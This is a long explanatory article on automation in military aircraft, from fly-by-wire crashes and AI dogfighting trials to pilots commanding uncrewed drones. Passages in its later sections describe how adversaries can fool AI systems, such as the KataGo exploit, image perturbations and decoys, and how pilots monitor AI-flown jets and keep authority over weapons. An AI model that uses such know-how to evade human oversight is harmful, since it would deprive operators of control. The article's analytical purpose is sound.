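Bad sensor information had already contributed to another loss. Air Combat Command's *ACC Releases Accident Investigation Board results for Oct. crash* describes an F-35A that crashed in October 2022 as the third of four aircraft coming in to land at Hill Air Force Base in Utah. The pilot felt a rumble as the jet met disturbed air from the aircraft ahead. This air disrupted the flight-control computer's measurements, and the computer's responses left the jet out of control too low for the pilot to recover.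 He had followed too closely, but he had no reason to expect that a few seconds of rough air would make the computer respond wrongly.

### The Gripen crashes

The Swedish Gripen is another fighter designed to be unstable for agility. On 2 February 1989, the first prototype was landing in gusty wind at the end of its sixth flight when it began to swing violently from side to side, according to Aeroseum's *The Gripen*. The test pilot, Lars Rådeström, tried to abandon the landing but hit the runway. He escaped with a broken elbow and minor injuries.

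On 8 August 1993 he was displaying an early production Gripen over central Stockholm when he lost control again. He ejected, and the jet fell on an island near a crowded bridge without killing anyone.

Both accidents involved pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections arrive too late and make a movement worse. Despite the name, the pilot and the control system together caused the oscillation in these jets. The control surfaces on the wings and nose can move only so fast, and they lag behind the pilot's commands when the pilot demands faster movement.

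As an illustration, using figures that are not the Gripen's, suppose the pilot's stick movements command a control surface to swing 20 degrees each way in a smooth one-second cycle. At its fastest, the surface would have to move at about 126 degrees a second. If it can manage only 50, it swings 12.5 degrees each way and reverses about 0.14 seconds after the stick does. A pilot who sees the nose responding too slowly will naturally move the stick further. Doubling the command doesn't move the surface any further, but it increases the delay to about 0.20 seconds, so trying harder makes the problem worse. In an unstable aircraft, the computer must also use those surfaces to keep the nose under control, and it can't do so while they are already moving as fast as they can.

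SHK (1993), the Swedish accident investigation authority's report on the Stockholm crash, lists the software as version R9:13. It also describes a limiter that stopped the pilot from exceeding limits on angle of attack and load. The limiter did not protect against large, rapid stick movements like Rådeström's. The software amplified those movements so strongly that the control surfaces could not move fast enough to follow them.

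The manufacturer and the Swedish defence authorities knew that such movements could set off a growing oscillation, but they thought it so unlikely that they did not tell the pilots. So Rådeström, who had already crashed one Gripen, flew low over a city without a warning that could have led him to move the stick more gently.

Testing had not resolved the problem. SHK's list of terms describes a "pilot confidence test" as a flight that the pilot plans within the limits already opened for testing. Such a flight could have exposed the problem only if the pilot happened to make the dangerous movements. Saab, the manufacturer, later changed the software so that the control surfaces reverse more promptly when the pilot reverses the stick, even if the surfaces are moving at full speed.

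*JAS-kommissionens rapport om Gripen-projektet* (1994), in the Swedish Air Force magazine FV-nytt, summarises a parliamentary commission's verdict. The commission was satisfied with what the responsible agencies had told the government, but said the government should have told parliament more clearly about the control system's problems before the 1989 crash. It also thought that the consortium building the Gripen and the state's defence procurement agency had taken steps to strengthen their expertise, which should make it possible to design a good control system.

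### The accidents that did not happen

The F-35A accidents at Eglin, Hill and Eielson destroyed aircraft worth about $540 million, and each led to a public report. The Air Force does not convene an investigation board when flight-control software prevents a stall. Accident reports therefore show how automation can fail, but not whether crews would be safer without it. Auto GCAS is unusual because its recoveries are recorded, so people can judge whether the aircraft was about to crash.

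Sometimes automation has performed so clearly better than pilots that the armed forces tell them not to interfere. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the stick. Kahn explains that the computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck safely, and that manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot must still monitor the launch closely, according to the flight manual.

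Long-term accident rates are consistent with a large benefit from automation. The US Air Force had about 44 major accidents per 100,000 flying hours in 1947, and between one and two in most years since the 1990s. Automation doesn't account for the whole fall, because engines became more reliable, training improved, and simulators let pilots practise emergencies without risking an aircraft. The Air Force has also changed what it counts as a major accident.

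Airliners are a somewhat closer comparison. Those with fly-by-wire limits have had far fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight than the previous generation. Airbus, which publishes such figures, has a commercial interest in them because it sells fly-by-wire aircraft, and the newer airliners differ in other ways too. But the gap is large, and the limits are meant to prevent this kind of accident.

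For fighters, the best evidence would compare the rate of control-related losses in similar aircraft, flying similar missions, with and without a particular function. Air forces rarely create that comparison, because they fit a new control system to a whole new type of aircraft. The comparison would also not help much if a pilot's aircraft can't fly without its computer, because the practical choice is then between better and worse software. The three F-35A crashes suggest that engineers should test that software more thoroughly for bounced landings, false ground signals and disturbed air.

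### Does hand-flying skill fade?

Research on airline pilots supports Bainbridge's warning, but suggests that thinking skills may fade more than manual flying skills. Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their manual flying and instrument scanning were mostly sound, if a little rusty, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew tended to do worse on such tasks.

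Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found a loss of handling skill when they asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach by hand, without the usual guidance on their displays. Short-haul pilots, who land often, flew more precisely than long-haul pilots. Recent practice explained more of the difference than total experience did.

An F-35 pilot flies more manoeuvres in a week than a long-haul pilot does, so the airline results probably overstate any loss of handling skill in fighter squadrons. If the loss of thinking skills carries over to fighter pilots, sensor fusion is a greater concern than fly-by-wire. A pilot who has never had to decide whether three symbols stand for one aircraft may find it hard to do so when the software gets it wrong. Bainbridge made a similar point about automated plants, whose operators were relying on skills from years of manual control that their successors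 would not have.

Air forces try to preserve pilots' skills by setting minimum numbers of sorties, testing pilots every year and making them practise handling failures in simulators. Flying hours are expensive, though. According to a headline in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Air Force requested 1.1 million flying hours for 2027 but thinks its pilots need more. Simulators are cheaper and let pilots rehearse dangerous failures, but only those that engineers already know how to reproduce. After the Eglin crash, pilots repeated the fast landing in an F-35 simulator and recovered, because the simulator did not behave as the real aircraft had.

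## Can an AI fly and fight while the pilot does other work?

In 2019 DARPA began Air Combat Evolution, a programme to develop AI that pilots would trust to fly a dogfight while they attended to the wider battle. In a dogfight, aircraft within sight of each other manoeuvre for a shot, usually from behind. Long-range combat has gradually become the main kind, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). But pilots have to master dogfighting manoeuvres before they move on to harder missions, and DARPA started there for the same reason, according to Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. Dogfighting also suits a computer because it is largely a problem of geometry.

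The programme's first stage took place entirely in simulation. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) explains that DARPA wanted to know whether AI agents (programs that control the aircraft) could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. Eight teams reached the trials.

### How Lockheed Martin trained its agent

Lockheed Martin's agent came second, and Pope and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company at the time, published its design. Fifty times per simulated second, the agent received exact figures for its own speed, height, attitude and control positions, and for its opponent's position, speed and attitude. It then set the F-16's main controls, which are the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle.

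The agent did damage automatically whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree-wide cone extending from the agent's nose. The damage per second was (3,000 − d) / 2,500, where d was the distance in feet, so damage built up twice as fast at 500 feet as at 1,750 feet. An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or went below 1,000 feet. If neither aircraft had lost after five minutes, the fight was a draw.

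An untrained agent moving the controls at random would almost never get an opponent into so narrow a cone, and without any points it would have nothing to learn from. The engineers therefore gave it points for getting closer to a shot, a technique called reward shaping. They used pilots' advice to decide what deserved points. For a controller that learned to stay behind the opponent, the main rewards and penalties at each step were roughly these:

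| Situation | Points |
|---|---|
| Behind the opponent and pointing at it | 1 |
| Closing on the opponent from behind | Up to 1 for every 500 feet per second |
| Opponent in the agent's sights at a suitable range | Up to 3 |
| Opponent pointing straight at the agent | −1 |
| Agent in the opponent's sights | Down to −3 |
| Following so closely that it might overshoot | Down to −2 |
| Flying too low | Down to −4 |

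The penalty for low flying rose from almost nothing at 1,400 feet to nearly the full 4 points at 1,200 feet, so the agent had a reason to pull up well before it reached the 1,000-foot limit.

Training used two neural networks, one to choose control commands and the other to predict how many points would follow from them. The training software corrected the second network by comparing its predictions with the points the agent then collected. It also adjusted the first network towards commands with high predicted scores, with a bonus for varied commands so that the agent kept exploring.

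Each step of delay multiplied a point's value by 0.99, so a point one second away was worth about 0.6 and a point five seconds away about 0.08. A controller trained this way optimizes mostly for the next few seconds. Lockheed's engineers trained three such controllers. One held position behind the opponent, and the other two took shots from any direction, one of them accepting more risk for more damage. A separate network chose among the three ten times a second. Because it took fewer steps per second, a point five seconds away was still worth about 0.6, so its choices could account for events further ahead.

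The agent first trained against easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than half its fights, it faced harder opponents, including earlier versions of itself, and trained more against those it had difficulty beating. Training a controller took up to a month.

When the finished agent ran on a different type of graphics chip, the same network with the same inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million. Repeated 50 times a second, these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The engineers fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places. They were able to do so because they could rerun the same fight and compare the results, which is impossible in the air.

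### Five wins to none

Johns Hopkins APL, the university laboratory that hosted the contest, reported that on 20 August 2020 an AI agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", in all five fights. Lockheed's agent, which had lost to Heron's in the final, also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

Both agents took shots while flying straight at their opponents. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) compared the contest to playing chicken. Air Force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because they risk a collision, so the human pilot had spent a career avoiding the agents' most effective move.

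A head-on pass also rewards precise, rapid aiming. At a combined speed of 1,200 miles an hour, two aircraft cross the scoring zone, from 3,000 feet to 500 feet apart, in about 1.4 seconds. In that time the agent can correct its aim 70 times, while a pilot who needs a few tenths of a second to react can do so perhaps four or five times. The simulation also awarded full points for geometry alone, whereas a real pilot would have had to allow for the time bullets take to arrive and would probably have been less willing to risk a collision.

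The usual objection to the result is that the agents had perfect information about the opponent. Browne, Harp and colleagues write in *Ready, Fire, Aim*, a 2025 article in the Air Force journal *Æther*, that the human pilot had no such advantage. This is a little unfair to the organisers. Pope and colleagues report that the pilot's virtual-reality headset showed the distance and angle to the opponent, and an icon pointing towards the opponent when it was out of view. But the pilot had to read all this while flying in an unfamiliar headset, whereas the agent received it as numbers.

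Lockheed's defeat by Heron shows how much an agent's behavior depends on its reward. Lockheed's agent got more shots than Heron's, but from further away, where they did less damage. Inside 800 feet, it tended to break off and look for a better position while Heron's agent kept attacking. Pope and colleagues think this happened because they gave both aircraft ten times the normal health in training to make fights last longer, so the agent learned to favor position over a quick win.

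Their published reward formula suggests another cause. The agent earned points for having the opponent in its sights, but these fell sharply at close range, to about 2 per cent of the maximum at 800 feet. Under the contest's rules, a shot from that distance did 88 per cent of the maximum damage. If the engineers used the formula as printed, they gave the agent little reward for lining up some of the most damaging shots available.

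### From simulation to a real F-16

DARPA (2020) planned to test the algorithms next on real aircraft and to measure how much pilots trusted them. For the flight tests it used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. AI agents from four organisations flew the X-62A several times in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The opponents and weapons were simulated. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but noted some differences from the simulations.

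By September 2023, the teams had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, describes the last step, in which the X-62A fought F-16s flown by people. The crews began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, little more than a second apart if that was their combined speed.

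Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to switch the AI off, but never had to during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the agents could fly hard manoeuvres near another aircraft without alarming a test pilot, which was far from certain in 2020. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* reports that the teams had trained the agents to respect the aircraft's limits, avoid collisions, follow the rules for combat training and shoot only when the line of fire was clear. The 2020 agents had ignored these restrictions.

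The Pentagon did not tell DefenseScoop who had won, and no win rate has appeared since. The closest thing to a result is a pair of differing statements by Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force. In December 2023 he said DARPA had briefed him on tests of crewed against uncrewed fighters, and that the AI won "routinely" under the conditions DARPA had set. In May 2024, after flying in the X-62A, he said the AI was roughly even with an experienced pilot. He may have been describing different tests. Kendall was also responsible for a plan to buy large numbers of uncrewed combat jets, and had cited this programme as one of his reasons for going ahead.

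He attributed the machine's advantage to speed, saying an AI could act in a microsecond while the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second. Lockheed's simulated agent issued a command every 20,000 microseconds. That is still at least ten times faster than the pilot, but an aircraft weighing more than ten tonnes takes time to respond to either one's commands.

Kendall's flight attracted more attention than the 21 before it. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reports that the jet carried him at more than 550 miles an hour as it chased a crewed aircraft. The Air Force announced that neither he nor the safety pilot had touched the controls during the flight. Browne and colleagues, three of whom trained at the Test Pilot School that operates the X-62A, knew this was wrong. They asked the Air Force about it, and the Air Force corrected its announcement.

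The AI had flown only parts of the flight. According to Browne and colleagues, the X-62A could not by itself take off, travel to the test area, set up the fight, end it safely or land. It also needed the other aircraft to transmit its position continuously, which a real enemy would not do.

### What the pilot does meanwhile

A safety pilot who watches the AI with a hand near the switch isn't free to manage a battle. DARPA studied battle management separately in the L-29, a small two-seat jet trainer that the University of Iowa operates. Cockpit sensors recorded the pilot's physical responses while the pilot worked on a battle-management task and the AI appeared to the pilot to be fighting a dogfight. In early flights the aircraft could not yet fly itself, so a second pilot in the front seat moved the controls, following the AI's instructions.

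Researchers could then see how often the pilot looked up from the task to check on the fight. A pilot who trusts the AI should look up less often and get more of the other work done. The programme also ran trust tests in simulators in January 2023 and planned more in the X-62A for later that year.

Measuring what pilots do in this way is better than asking them whether they trust the machine. But a pilot who never looks up may have good reason for confidence or may have stopped paying attention, and the recording is the same in both cases. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to make the AI fly badly now and then and see whether the pilot noticed. Parasuraman's volunteers missed most failures of a machine that had been consistently reliable, and a dogfight leaves much less time to recover from a failure.

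DARPA's account of the tests gives no results for how much attention the pilots kept on the AI or how well they managed the battle. Whether an AI can fly and fight while the pilot does other work depends more on those two results than on whether the AI wins.

### Longer ranges and real sensors

In June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the defence company Helsing announced that an AI agent called Centaur had flown a Gripen E fighter three times. Centaur manoeuvred the jet in long-range engagements and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight the opponent was a real aircraft, an older Gripen D. Saab keeps the Gripen E's flight-control software separate from its tactical software, so the engineers could add Centaur without changing the code that keeps the jet stable.

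Deciding when to fire is a different kind of job from steering. Firing too early can waste the missile, and waiting too long can expose the shooter to an enemy missile. Centaur recommended when to fire, taking on part of a decision that pilots had made themselves, though the pilot still had to agree. The companies were describing their own product after three flights, and they gave no score that could be compared with a human pilot's.

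The Have Remy project used the X-62A to practise dodging missiles. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* explains that Lockheed Martin and the Test Pilot School trained agents in randomly varied simulations and picked the best for flight. Pilots took off, handed control to the AI with a tablet, and stood by while it flew evasive manoeuvres. The missiles were simulated, and SlashGear gives no figure for how many the aircraft escaped. Missile evasion is a promising task to hand over, since it demands precise timing just when g-forces make it hard for a pilot to think. But simulated missiles behave as their programmers expect, and the enemy's missiles may behave differently.

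In April 2026, the X-62A intercepted another aircraft without using information from the target. For a test series called Have Heat, it carried the Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that detects other aircraft by their heat. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), an AI agent used the pod's data to steer the jet into position against a T-38, a crewed training jet, and completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. The company and the Air Force revealed the tests that August (D'Urso, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026).

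New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* defends the earlier use of simulated targets. Engineers commonly hold everything else steady while they test one part of a system, and real sensor data are noisy and incomplete. On that view, Have Heat was the next step in a sensible sequence. The step was important because an infrared sensor measures distance poorly, so the agent had less information than exact coordinates would have provided. The sensor also emits no signals, so an aircraft can use it to approach without revealing itself.

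Lockheed Martin reports the 27 completed intercepts but not how many were attempted. An intercept ends before the fighting starts, once the aircraft is in a good position to attack. The company says delegating such work gives pilots "bandwidth" for tactical information, but it offers no measurement of this, and the safety pilots were presumably watching the AI.

A parallel series, Have Holidays, tested an agent from another supplier and stricter software rules for keeping the aircraft within user-set limits. Further upgrades will add a radar and modern data links, according to the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026). An agent with both would have to handle conflicting sensor data.

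The X-62A is a unique research aircraft, so success with it did not show that AI could fly an ordinary fighter. In July 2026 an AI agent flew a standard F-16 modified under a programme called VENOM. According to DARPA (2026), the modification connects the AI to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot can move between human and AI control with one switch. The F-16s had begun flying in June to check that the new equipment was safe (DVIDS, *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, 2026). A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the AI and make sure each flight meets its test objectives.

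### The case for doubt

Browne and colleagues think the Air Force is planning around abilities that AI does not have. All four were serving officers. Three had trained at the Test Pilot School, and one commanded a support squadron at a drone base. Pilots have an interest in the future of piloted aircraft, but these officers have also seen the test programme up close. They favour continued research but object, for three reasons, to buying autonomous combat aircraft in large numbers before the aircraft have shown they can fight.

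A pilot's displays can be wrong about where aircraft are and whose they are. Experienced pilots notice when the displays don't make sense and look for more information. The early AI agents never had to do this because they received the correct information. *Ready, Fire, Aim* compares this problem with the one facing self-driving cars, which still had trouble with bad weather and unpredictable people after more than $100 billion of investment.

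Have Heat partly answers this objection. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, lists what the X-62A's tests had left out by then: real sensors, contested environments, opponents who don't cooperate, and missions other than air combat. Have Heat added real sensors within a year. It did not test whether the agent could tell a hostile aircraft from a friendly one, because the T-38 was the agreed target. The pod may also have done most of the perceiving, since it gave the agent targeting information and the agent did not have to find the jet in a raw image.

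In its comparison with cars, the article says that Waymo had yet to deploy fully autonomous vehicles successfully, but when it was published the company was already carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. Those cars rely on detailed maps and on other drivers who mostly want to avoid a crash, so their success is limited evidence of how an AI would perform in combat. It still weakens the claim that perception is a nearly insurmountable barrier.

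AI often fails in conditions unlike those it trained on. Browne and colleagues cite a program for detecting breast cancer whose accuracy fell from 93 to 70 per cent when researchers moved it to a different hospital. Air forces have hardly any examples of real combat to train an AI on. The last two documented American kills of crewed aircraft in air combat that Browne and colleagues could find were in 1999 and 2017.

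Reinforcement learning avoids some of this because the agent produces its own experience by fighting in simulation, but the simulation has to be accurate. Simulations of flight were accurate enough that agents trained on simulated F-16s controlled a real one, though the teams had to keep changing the software. Engineers have decades of measurements of how an F-16 flies, but far fewer of how an enemy's radar, jammers and missiles will behave in a war, and they can't simulate a tactic that nobody has thought of. Randomly varying the simulation, as the Have Remy teams did, prepares an agent for variations on what its designers know about.

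Attackers can deliberately fool image-recognition programs. Small stickers on a stop sign have made one classify it as a speed limit sign. In another study, changes too slight for a person to see made programs misidentify military vehicles in radar images up to 64 per cent of the time. The programs can report high confidence in a wrong answer, so the crew gets no warning.

The most relevant example is KataGo, because it learned the board game Go by playing against itself and was far better than any human. Researchers trained a second program to find KataGo's weaknesses, and it won more than 97 per cent of their games. People then learned the trick and beat KataGo too. Browne and colleagues mistakenly attribute the 97 per cent rate to amateurs. What actually happened is more worrying for air forces, because it shows that an agent can beat every opponent it normally meets and still have a flaw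 that an enemy could find by machine and teach its pilots to exploit. The enemy would need a copy of the agent or many chances to play against it, which is much harder to get with a secret fighter program than with a public Go program, although software recovered from a crashed aircraft might be enough.

The flights since 2025 provide no evidence about this third objection, because no published test has set an AI-flown fighter against people trying to fool it.

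### An enemy who hides, jams and brings friends

DARPA's managers are fairly open about how much work remains. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School during the X-62A dogfights and then ran the VENOM work, says "many hard questions remain" about how AI will perform in the confusion of modern war and whether crews can trust it. He said this while promoting the programme, which makes the admission more credible.

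Jamming would deprive an agent of information or give it false information. A radar jammer can hide an aircraft's distance or create targets that aren't there, and flares can draw an infrared sensor away from the real aircraft. An agent trained on clean data may mistake a decoy for a real aircraft and turn towards it. A cautious agent may break off a good attack whenever the data becomes doubtful, which would help the enemy almost as much. Pilots can also deceive an agent without electronics, by flying two fighters so close together that they look like one and then separating at the last moment.

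Adding more aircraft also makes the problem harder. With four fighters on each side, there are 256 ways for the friendly aircraft to pick one target each, before anyone decides when to shoot or who should hold back. Most of those choices are bad, and the good ones change as aircraft turn, run short of fuel or fire their missiles. Looking five seconds ahead worked for Lockheed's agent in a dogfight, but it would be of little use when a missile may take a minute or more to arrive. The agent would also have to identify which nearby aircraft were on its own side.

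DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is meant to tackle long-range fights between groups of aircraft. It will use the converted VENOM F-16s. With several of them, DARPA can put more than one AI-flown fighter into the same fight, which it could not do with the X-62A alone. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* adds that AIR's agents will have to work with incomplete information and in conditions that shift away from those they trained in. DARPA hopes the work will lead to pilots commanding teams of uncrewed jets.

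## How many uncrewed aircraft can one crew command?

A collaborative combat aircraft is an uncrewed jet that flies with crewed fighters and carries out tasks they assign. The US Air Force intends to have 500 ready for combat by 2032 and 1,000 in all, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026). Anduril and General Atomics won production contracts in June 2026. The drones carry extra missiles and sensors, and they cost less than crewed fighters, so a commander can risk them more readily.

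The Air Force plans to pair two uncrewed aircraft with each fighter, but Military Times reports that testing suggests pilots may be able to command more. The number depends on how much attention each drone needs and how much the pilot can spare while flying the fighter.

### What the pilot has to do

The pilot gives the drone a task, such as patrolling an area or intercepting a particular aircraft, and software on the drone works out the route and manoeuvres. The pilot then has to keep track of the drone's position and fuel, and check that it is doing what the pilot meant. If the drone meets something its software can't handle, such as an unexpected missile battery or a failed sensor, the pilot has to work out what is wrong and give it a new order. Somebody also has to authorise the use of its weapons.

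The pilot does this battle management while flying a fighter, so even a drone that flies itself perfectly adds to the pilot's workload.

Authorising weapons could take a lot of a pilot's attention or very little, depending on the method. In a statement quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), the Air Force promised that a human "retains authority over weapons release decisions" throughout development and testing. The U.S. Air Force (2026) again emphasised human oversight when one of Anduril's YFQ-44A drones fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target in July 2026. A pilot could approve every shot, approve a target in advance, or veto a shot the software is about to take. Approving every shot takes the most attention, and the promise about development and testing does not settle which method pilots would use in a war.

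The drones also affect other crews. A panel on the programme argued in Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen* that every flight in a large strike force must trust the drones to stay in their assigned airspace. A crew that doesn't will probably radio the pilot in charge of them, who then has another call to answer.

### The fan-out estimate

Computer scientists have a simple formula for the number of robots one person can run, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up to that level, including the time spent thinking about the problem. The formula is:

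fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60 / 20 + 1 = 4. While the first drone works alone, the person can attend to three others for 20 seconds each.

A pilot who is also flying can't give the drones full attention. In this example, each drone takes up 20 seconds in every 80, or a quarter of one person's attention. If flying takes up half the pilot's attention, the other half is enough for two drones. Two drones per pilot matches the Air Force's planned ratio, but only because of the numbers chosen for this example.

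Even two may be too many, because the calculation leaves the pilot no spare capacity. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. A pilot who spends half the time flying and a quarter of it on one drone is already busy 75 per cent of the time. Attention does not divide this neatly, since a practised pilot can hold a heading while thinking about something else. But the attention that flying requires also varies from minute to minute, and is probably greatest in a fight, when the drones need the most direction.

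Designers can raise fan-out by making the drone able to work alone for longer or by making it quicker to instruct. Olsen and Goodrich warn that improving one can worsen the other. A robot that accepts very detailed instructions may run for a long time without help, but writing them may take so long that nothing is gained. They also point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. For a combat aircraft, the loss of speed would outweigh that gain.

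### When everything goes wrong at once

The formula assumes that drones need help one at a time, but one enemy missile launch could force the pilot to redirect every drone and defend the fighter too. If four drones need 20 seconds each at the same moment, the last one waits a minute. At the speed Bagwell gave for a fighter, it flies 14 kilometres in that minute, following an order that no longer makes sense.

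Cummings and Mitchell changed the formula by adding the time a drone waits for help to the interaction time. In the example, an average wait of 20 seconds would cut the fan-out from 4 to 60 / (20 + 20) + 1 = 2.5. A drone may wait because the person is busy with another drone or has not noticed that it needs help.

In the experiment that measured these delays, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Nine of them had flown aircraft, for an average of 120 hours. The drones flew themselves along planned routes, and the participants had to change the plans when new threats or targets appeared, which happened either 7 or 13 times in each half-hour session. The simulation ran several times faster than real time. The participants also had to answer questions from a simulated commander, but did not have to fly anything.

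Each person used one of four versions of the software. The first listed the schedule as a table, and the second drew it as a timeline. The third added recommendations for avoiding busy periods. The fourth armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

On average, drones waited 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed help, and 35 seconds because the operator was busy with another drone. Allowing for all the delays cut the estimated number of drones one person could control by between 36 per cent, in the group with automatic firing, and 67 per cent.

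The group that received recommendations struggled most. They spent their free moments trying to perfect the future schedule and lost track of what the drones were currently doing. Only three people used each version, so the result could be partly chance, but it is a good reason to test advice software before putting it in a cockpit. A fighter pilot would probably miss more than these participants did, because the pilot would also be flying an aircraft.

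The number of drones a pilot can command also depends on how long the pilot thinks each one can work alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates this estimate from the time a robot can actually work alone. In that study, the two most common formulas both overestimated how many robots people could run. If a drone can work alone for one minute, a pilot who expects it to need help after 20 seconds will check it three times a minute when once would do. A pilot who expects it to last two minutes may not check it until a minute after it has stopped being useful.

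### Ten Apache pilots and one drone

The US Army tested drone control with helicopter crews in an AH-64D Apache simulator in July and August 2007. Crews could receive a drone's video, steer its camera or direct its flight. *AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment* (Durbin and Hicks, 2009) reports that ten Apache pilots, working in crews of two, flew daytime missions over a simulated part of Afghanistan after two days of training. One pilot flew the helicopter while the co-pilot/gunner used the drone to find targets.

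The crews rated their workload on the Bedford scale, where 1 to 3 means enough spare capacity for other tasks and 4 to 6 means other tasks suffer. Two experienced Apache pilots watched the missions and also rated the crews' workload.

| | Crew's own rating | Observers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Co-pilot/gunner | 2.6 | 4.9 |

Both sets of ratings put the workload in the tolerable range. The Army required ratings no higher than 6 and aimed for no higher than 5, a goal the gunners only just met in the observers' ratings. Gunners estimated that a similar mission without the drone would have rated 3.0, slightly higher than with it. They said the drone gave them another sensor to manage, but its steep downward view made targets easier to find. It could also spot targets from further away, which gave the crew more time.

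The observers' ratings may be more accurate. They could see every display and the position of every enemy vehicle, so they noticed mistakes that the crews missed. They came from the Army offices responsible for the Apache and its requirements, which had no obvious reason to make the new equipment look harder to use. Gunners also dropped tasks, sometimes without realising it. They occasionally missed radio calls, let the helicopter's own camera drift to the end of its travel, or asked to direct the drone's flight and then became too busy to do so.

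Eye tracking showed that the gunners spent 49 per cent of the time looking at the drone's video and 6 per cent looking out of the window. The drone was probably not the reason they looked out so little. On a single comparison mission without one, the gunner looked out only 2 per cent of the time and spent most of the mission looking at the helicopter's own targeting display. The crew member flying the helicopter looked out about three-quarters of the time.

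In the study, a crew of two could manage one drone. The result is much weaker evidence about whether one person could manage two. The crew also did not always have to direct the drone themselves, because somebody else could fly it from a separate workstation.

### From a tablet to the cockpit displays

Later trials used jets. In a test by Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa, a human "battle manager" in an L-39, a two-seat training jet, used a touchscreen to command AI-controlled L-29s in real time, according to The Aviationist's *Battle Manager-Pilot Commands AI-controlled Aircraft In Real Time During Skunk Works Test*. The battle manager assigned targets to the L-29s, which fought mock enemies with simulated weapons. The test showed that someone in the air could give such orders and have aircraft carry them out. It did not establish how many aircraft that person could have handled,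 or whether a pilot flying alone could have done the same.

In October 2025, the pilot of an F-22, a single-seat stealth fighter, directed an uncrewed MQ-20 Avenger over Nevada. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* explains that both aircraft carried new radios and that the pilot gave orders with a tablet. The radios matter because the F-22 avoids detection partly by transmitting very little, which has made it hard to connect even to other crewed aircraft. Defense One (2025) reports that General Atomics, which makes the MQ-20, paid for its part of the work while competing for the Air Force's drone contract.

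Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-22, said the flight pointed to a future in which single-seat pilots command drones through "simple and intuitive interfaces". But SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force Test* cites a General Atomics vice president's admission to The War Zone that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is really hard. His company had just taken part in a successful tablet test, so he had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

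To use a tablet, a pilot has to look down and touch the right spot, often with a gloved finger in a shaking cockpit. Hard turns also make the pilot's arm much heavier. Army pilots told investigators that they were too busy to watch their tablets when flying near Washington, even though they had a second pilot beside them and no enemy to fight.

In February 2026, an F-22 pilot again commanded an MQ-20 over California, using an interface running in the fighter instead of a tablet, according to SlashGear. The pilot sent the drone on patrol, changed its route and directed it in simulated attacks. SlashGear describes the new interface as more seamless, which is plausible, but gives no measurements comparing the two. Tablets are still in use. Naval Aviation News (2026) reports that F-35 pilots used them to control several drones at once in a Navy simulator.

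The Air Force then tried one of the drones it is buying. In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave broad orders to a YFQ-44A, and software on the drone turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force has not disclosed what those tasks were or how the software worked. The YFQ-44A had already flown alongside F-35s, but Newdick (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, describes that as a step towards teaming rather than a demonstration of it.

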